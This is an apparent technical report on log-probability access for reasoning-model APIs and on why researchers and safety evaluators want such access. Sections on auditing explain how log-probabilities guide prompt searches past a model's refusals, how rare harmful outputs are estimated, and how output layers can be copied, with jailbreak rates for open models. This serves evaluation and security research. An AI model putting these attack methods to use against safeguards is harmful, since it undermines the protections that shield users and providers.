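Users' reports from 2026 suggest that the documented support was unreliable. One user in the GPT-5.2 thread tested four models with different list lengths. GPT-5.1 returned lists of five tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 accepted a length of one but returned an error for two or more. If the caller set the length but omitted a second setting that includes log-probabilities in the response, the request succeeded but returned none.

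These failures look more like a bug than a policy. The error had code 500, which means something went wrong on the server. OpenAI's API uses other errors for deliberate refusals, including a 403 error for callers who are not allowed to request log-probabilities from the model. A second user later got a list of 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still returned the error.

In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a short greeting without a required format, but an empty list when the request used structured outputs, the feature that forces an answer into a format the developer specifies. GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases. The user wanted confidence scores for classification labels, and developers often use structured outputs for classification.

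### DeepSeek, xAI and Google

Other companies' models show that reasoning does not rule out log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues collected them from Grok 4, a reasoning model. They also got lists of up to 20 tokens from DeepSeek's models, but that figure covers the company as a whole, so it is unclear whether its reasoning mode returned them. This matters less for DeepSeek because it publishes R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read the log-probabilities of both the trace and the answer.

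The evidence about Google's Gemini models is thin. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin describes getting an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them with Gemini. The exchange does not show what Google's own interface returns when a Gemini model reasons.

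### Why one response shows only one trace

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a trace and $a$ an answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes trace $r$, and the second is the probability that it gives answer $a$ after that trace. The sum runs over every trace the model could write, but a response contains only one. The log-probabilities of the answer tokens therefore give $P(a \mid x, r)$ only for that trace.

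Suppose six of every ten traces lead to A and four lead to B, and each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The overall probability of A is

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

The API would report a probability of 0.99 every time, for A after six of the traces and for B after the other four. If A is right, four of the ten answers are wrong, yet a cascade that accepts any answer above 0.90 would accept all ten. A model that answered directly with the same overall probabilities would give A a probability of 0.598, because all of its uncertainty would be in the answer token, whereas a reasoning model's answer may have been determined hundreds of tokens earlier.

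Nobody can add up all the traces, because even with only 1,000 positions and two plausible tokens at each, there would be about $10^{301}$ of them. Getting the log-probabilities of the trace itself would not solve the problem either. A 1,000-token trace with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, and the caller cannot learn from that number where the other traces lead.

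The caller can instead sample several responses and either count the answers or average the probabilities reported for A. How much the reported probabilities help depends on whether the traces settle the answer. The table compares the example above with a model that gives A a probability of 0.60 after every trace:

| | Traces settle the answer | Traces leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Reported for A after one trace | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.60 |
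| Overall probability of A | 0.598 | 0.60 |
| Standard error from counting ten answers | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Standard error from averaging ten reported values | 0.152 | 0 |

Log-probabilities barely improve on counting in the first column, whereas in the second, a single response with log-probabilities gives the exact overall probability. The first column is probably closer to normal use, because reasoning models write traces to settle the answer.

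### Confidence after reasoning

Research on open models is consistent with this. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, a small model solving the school mathematics problems described earlier grew more confident in its wrong answers the longer it reasoned. A high probability after a long trace may mainly show that the answer agrees with the trace, including any mistake in it.

The overall probability, by contrast, can be too low. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, for instance, became underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics problems. In the example with A and B, 0.99 might therefore overestimate the chance that an answer is right, and 0.60 might underestimate it. Models trained specifically to reason may behave differently from these base models.

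The log-probabilities of trace tokens could in principle show where the model was uncertain, but averaging them can hide this. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a probability of 0.95 and one, the digit on which the whole solution depends, has a probability of 0.50. The length-averaged score, converted back to a probability, is 0.949, compared with 0.950 if every token had a probability of 0.95. A score based on the lowest token probability would flag the digit, but it would also flag many harmless choices of wording. Callers of OpenAI's reasoning models can't use either score because they receive neither the trace nor its log-probabilities.

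### Possible reasons for withholding them

OpenAI's changelog and model guides document the restriction without explaining it, so its motives are a matter of inference.

Engineering effort is a plausible reason. In 2024, OpenAI presented the missing settings as limits of a beta version, which suggests unfinished work. A user in the GPT-5 thread claims that OpenAI uses a separate calculation for the log-probabilities it returns, to hide special tokens and the exact log-probabilities of unlikely tokens. If so, each new kind of model would need extra work, which would make the server errors of 2026 less surprising. But two years is a long time for a company of OpenAI's size to leave a feature unfinished, and log-probabilities are available for Grok 4.

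OpenAI may also have concluded that log-probabilities would be of little use. The sum over traces supports this view, because customers could easily mistake a reported 0.99 for the model's confidence in its answer. But there was demand for them. The developer who started the GPT-5 thread had used log-probabilities to judge answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove that check after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

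OpenAI has a documented policy of protecting hidden traces, but its stated reasons concern the text of the traces. The probabilities of a visible answer also depend on the trace before it, so an attacker might try to reconstruct the trace from these probabilities with a prompt inverter. Short top-k lists would make this difficult, as they did for Morris and colleagues' inverter, but some risk remains because an attacker could combine the lists from many positions in a long answer, as PILS does.

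Log-probabilities for the answer would also give a distiller soft labels, but only for the part of the response that comes after most of the reasoning. OpenAI has publicly described its efforts against distillation without naming this restriction as one of them. The strongest models have no mode that returns log-probabilities, which is consistent with a wish to stop distillation but also with the simpler explanation that these models always reason.

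OpenAI also fixed the repetition penalties, which secrecy alone does not explain because these penalties reveal little about a model. Restricting all these settings together suggests that OpenAI wanted to control how its reasoning models generate text. Engineering effort and limited usefulness seem to best explain the restrictions, and protection against copying may be another reason for the most capable models.

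On weaker evidence, a user posting in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suggests that log-probabilities reveal things OpenAI would rather hide, such as increasingly inconsistent results. The user also doubts that OpenAI's newer Responses API will ever return them. OpenAI later added log-probabilities to that API, and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 users above received theirs through it.

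### What developers use instead

The easiest substitute is to turn reasoning off, where the model allows it. This gives the probability of the model's answer without reasoning, but the model might answer differently if it reasoned first. A developer can also let the model reason and then use a second model's log-probabilities to judge the answer, as in *Proxy Confidence*.

Sampling repeated responses keeps the reasoning but multiplies the cost. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, ten responses of 2,000 tokens each cost 20 cents. If an answer has a probability of 0.60, the standard error of the estimated probability is still 0.15. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 96 responses and costs $1.92 per question. Asking the model to state its confidence is much cheaper but has the weaknesses described earlier.

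Companies have begun to sell probabilities as a separate product for questions with a fixed set of answers. OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on October 6, 2026, and made it generally available on October 22. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service built with GPT-6 Luna that answers up to ten times faster than the same model through the Responses API. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the API can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose from the developer's options or rate an input on a scale. One request can contain up to 400 questions.

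*Release* (Willison, 2026) gives an example in which the API is asked whether a photo of two pelicans contains any mammals, and it returns a probability of 0.0. A softmax never produces exactly zero, so if this number comes from token probabilities, OpenAI must round it. A log-probability would let a caller tell one chance in ten thousand from one in a million, but the rounded number would not. The service costs 10 cents per million input tokens and output is free, so checking 10,000 support tickets of 500 tokens each would cost 50 cents. TypeSafe's Jev, an earlier model of this kind, costs 4.2 cents per million but accepts only text.

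The cloud storage company Box tested OpenAI's service by having it decide where to send 30 insurance certificates. The service was about five times faster than the Responses API and equally accurate, and Box sends the cases where it is less confident to human reviewers. Thirty documents are too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy, because the standard error for a system that is right 90% of the time would be 5.5 percentage points.

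Developers still have to check these probabilities against known answers. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed that people often use a threshold of 0.50 without testing whether it suits their task. They recommend tuning the threshold, and calibrating the scores before treating them as confidence. OpenAI's guide, *Decisions*, also advises developers to set thresholds with labelled examples from their own application. A company may already have such labels, for instance in records of which team resolved each support ticket (Levin, 2026, *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*). The developer should first check that the records are correct and answer the same question as the model, since the team that resolved a ticket may not be the one that should have received it first.

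## Log-probability access for researchers and evaluators

A provider that withholds log-probabilities from ordinary customers could still give them to a few vetted outsiders, such as academics and the organizations that test new models for dangerous abilities. Researchers call this structured access. The model stays on the provider's servers, and each user gets only the access their work requires.

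### The case for a research API

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers used and lacked. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied a model the company had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, and the others relied on open models and public APIs. Seven interviewees, all academics, said a lack of access can decide which projects they take on.

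Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers build a separate research API. The API would give researchers logits, let them change the sampling method, keep old versions of a model available and allow fine-tuning. It would withhold weights and activations, partly because they are so sensitive. The most trusted researchers would get the most access, after signing confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide on applications.

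They give two main reasons for including logits. Researchers need output probabilities to calculate a model's perplexity. Probabilities are especially useful for research on robustness, meaning how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although the review included only seven papers on this. Most papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety needed little more than text, but they all date from before mid-April 2023, and several interviewees expected text to become less adequate as models improved.

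### Which tasks need probabilities

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for much deeper access. The table combines their list of techniques with Bucknall and Trager's point about perplexity:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text only | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks found on other models |
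| Output probabilities | Search for attacks guided by token probabilities, calculate perplexity |
| Gradients | Calculate which changes to a prompt would make an attack work |
| Activations and weights | Attack or interpret the model's internal representations |
| Fine-tuning | Look for harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden |

Log-probabilities help with attacks because they show partial progress. Suppose an auditor changes a prompt a few words at a time to get past a model's refusals. With text alone, the auditor sees the same refusal for nearly every version. Log-probabilities might show that one change raised the chance of a compliant answer from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, so the auditor knows to keep it.

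Casper and colleagues regard many such searches as inefficient substitutes for gradients, which give the same guidance more precisely and with far fewer queries. They therefore support log-probabilities as an improvement on text, but argue mainly for access to the model's internals. An auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights for this, because the provider could run the auditor's calculations on its own servers or let the auditor work on its premises.

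### Estimating how often a model gives a rare answer

Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the cost of one kind of evaluation. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model responds to a question with one particular harmful sentence, and the true probability is one in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 responses will contain one case on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

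The evaluator needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 10 million to estimate the rate to within 10% (one standard error). At GPT-6 Sol's price, 10 million responses of 100 tokens each would cost $10,000 for each question.

With prompt log-probabilities, the evaluator supplies the question and the sentence together and adds up the scores for the sentence's tokens:

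| Token | Probability after the text before it | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00001 | −11.513 |

This takes one request. With a top-20 list for generated tokens, it would take five, provided that the API lets the caller write the start of the model's answer and that each token is on its list.

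In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this shortcut on Claude models. They measured the probability of fixed harmful answers to hundreds of prompts, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

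A model can give the same harmful information in many wordings, so the probability of any one wording can be far below the probability of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and say repeated sampling is closer to what they want to measure but takes a lot of compute.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cover all wordings at a lower cost with a method called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If $P$ is the probability of an answer under the original model and $Q$ its probability under the altered one, the estimate from $n$ answers is

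$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose there are only two harmful answers. The original model gives them with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, and the altered model with 0.2 and 0.1. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be the first and 50 the second. They count as 0.0004 and 0.0002 each, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. The same number of answers from the original model would contain no harmful one 95% of the time.

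In tests on open models, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues changed the models' activations, which requires access to the internals, but they mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to alter a model. If one of these worked on a closed model, the evaluator would mainly need log-probabilities for text from both versions.

However, the two versions have to be similar. If their log-probabilities differ by 0.1 per token, the difference can add up to 30 over a 300-token answer. That is a probability ratio of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, and a few answers would dominate the average. Angell and colleagues can avoid this by having the altered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. The probabilities for the rest are then identical and cancel, so the evaluator needs scores only for the opening.

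Reasoning models are harder to test because the log-probability of an answer after one reasoning trace doesn't give the answer's overall probability. The evaluator would also have to score the opening of the trace, so the provider would have to accept and score text that it normally hides.

Log-probabilities also don't identify the prompts that cause trouble. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would lead small models, which always wrote their most likely token, to produce a given token. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their most accurate methods used gradients to search for prompts that produced the token. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), points out that auditors can miss a real failure if the estimate is too low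 and chase a false alarm if it is too high.

### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the EU's AI Act, mentions logits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

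An appendix requires providers to give evaluation teams adequate access before release, including "as appropriate" activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, and reasoning traces. Providers must also consider the security risks of deeper access. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators, who must have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. A provider can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

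The rules for testing after release are narrower. Providers must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to the version with the fewest safety measures, and to any reasoning traces. Logits are not on this list, so evaluators have a much weaker claim to them at this stage.

Even before release, "as appropriate" leaves much room for disagreement. Charnock and colleagues criticize the Code for not specifying when evaluators need each kind of access. Their proposal, which does not bind providers, would treat log-probabilities as part of the current state of the art, suitable for models considerably more capable than earlier ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding access to models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

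### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators often get only text, sometimes with reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design a new test, whatever the API returns. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, reasoning traces and a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results.

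The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It is unclear how many of these evaluations included log-probabilities. Access policies vary widely between companies, and some have given outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

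Researchers without such an agreement mostly use the public API. Some developers give them a discount, according to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). A discount makes repeated sampling more affordable, but it doesn't help with a model that returns no log-probabilities.

### Risks and costs for providers

Full logits would make it much easier to copy a model's output layer. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, an attacker could find the dimension and recover the layer up to a linear transformation with slightly more than 4,096 prompts, instead of the millions of requests the attack takes through logit bias. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, also list the risk that someone steals an evaluator's login, which would give the thief the same access as the evaluator without having signed an agreement.

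Confidentiality agreements cannot remove every risk. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies might inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. Strict agreements can also prevent researchers from publishing results, which defeats much of the purpose of independent research. Company staff also have to vet applicants, set up safeguards and answer questions, often shortly before a release.

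All of this work would benefit few people. Most evaluators can do a lot with text access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system with fewer risks than deeper access. But a small group is easier to supervise. OpenAI also already returns log-probabilities to the public for some models, so it would not have to build the feature from scratch.

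A provider could reduce the risk of leaks by returning only one number, the total log-probability of a text that the evaluator supplies. Bucknall and Trager mention a similar form of access, in which researchers name the tokens they want scored. The test for a rare sentence would still take one request per prompt. Finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 would take about 17 million requests, and recovering the output layer for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 410 million. A provider could easily notice or forbid that many requests. Returning only one number would, however, rule out research that needs whole distributions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different levels of access affect the risk of theft as an unanswered question.

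### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers can avoid these negotiations by studying an open-weight model, which gives them every logit as well as the gradients and activations. But it is hard to know which results also apply to a closed model.

Measured rates are the least likely to carry over. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been through safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

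| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look similar after one answer but very different after 10,000. Even within a single model, innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The rate of harmful answers from one of these models is therefore almost useless for estimating the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

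Attacks carry over from open models to closed ones more often. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by searching on an open model. An auditor can check whether an attack works on a closed model by reading the model's answers, so log-probabilities are needed only for the search.

A measurement method can also carry over to a closed model, if the evaluator tests it there on a behaviour common enough to count. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of answers, 10,000 samples contain about 100 cases, enough to show whether an estimate is roughly right. Passing this test doesn't prove that the method works for behaviours that occur once in 100,000 answers, but a method that fails at 1% is unlikely to do better at that lower rate.

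Researchers can't use open models to answer some questions because those models lack the ability being studied. One of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 wanted to study how models keep track of variables, which the largest closed models did well and open ones did poorly. Open models have improved a lot since then, but the same problem can still arise with abilities that appear first in closed models.

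Evaluators can measure log-probabilities on a downloaded copy of a model and apply the results to a hosted service. This works most directly when a company publishes the weights of the same model it sells access to, as DeepSeek does. The results may still be wrong for the service if the company adds a system prompt, filters the answers or stores the weights at lower precision.
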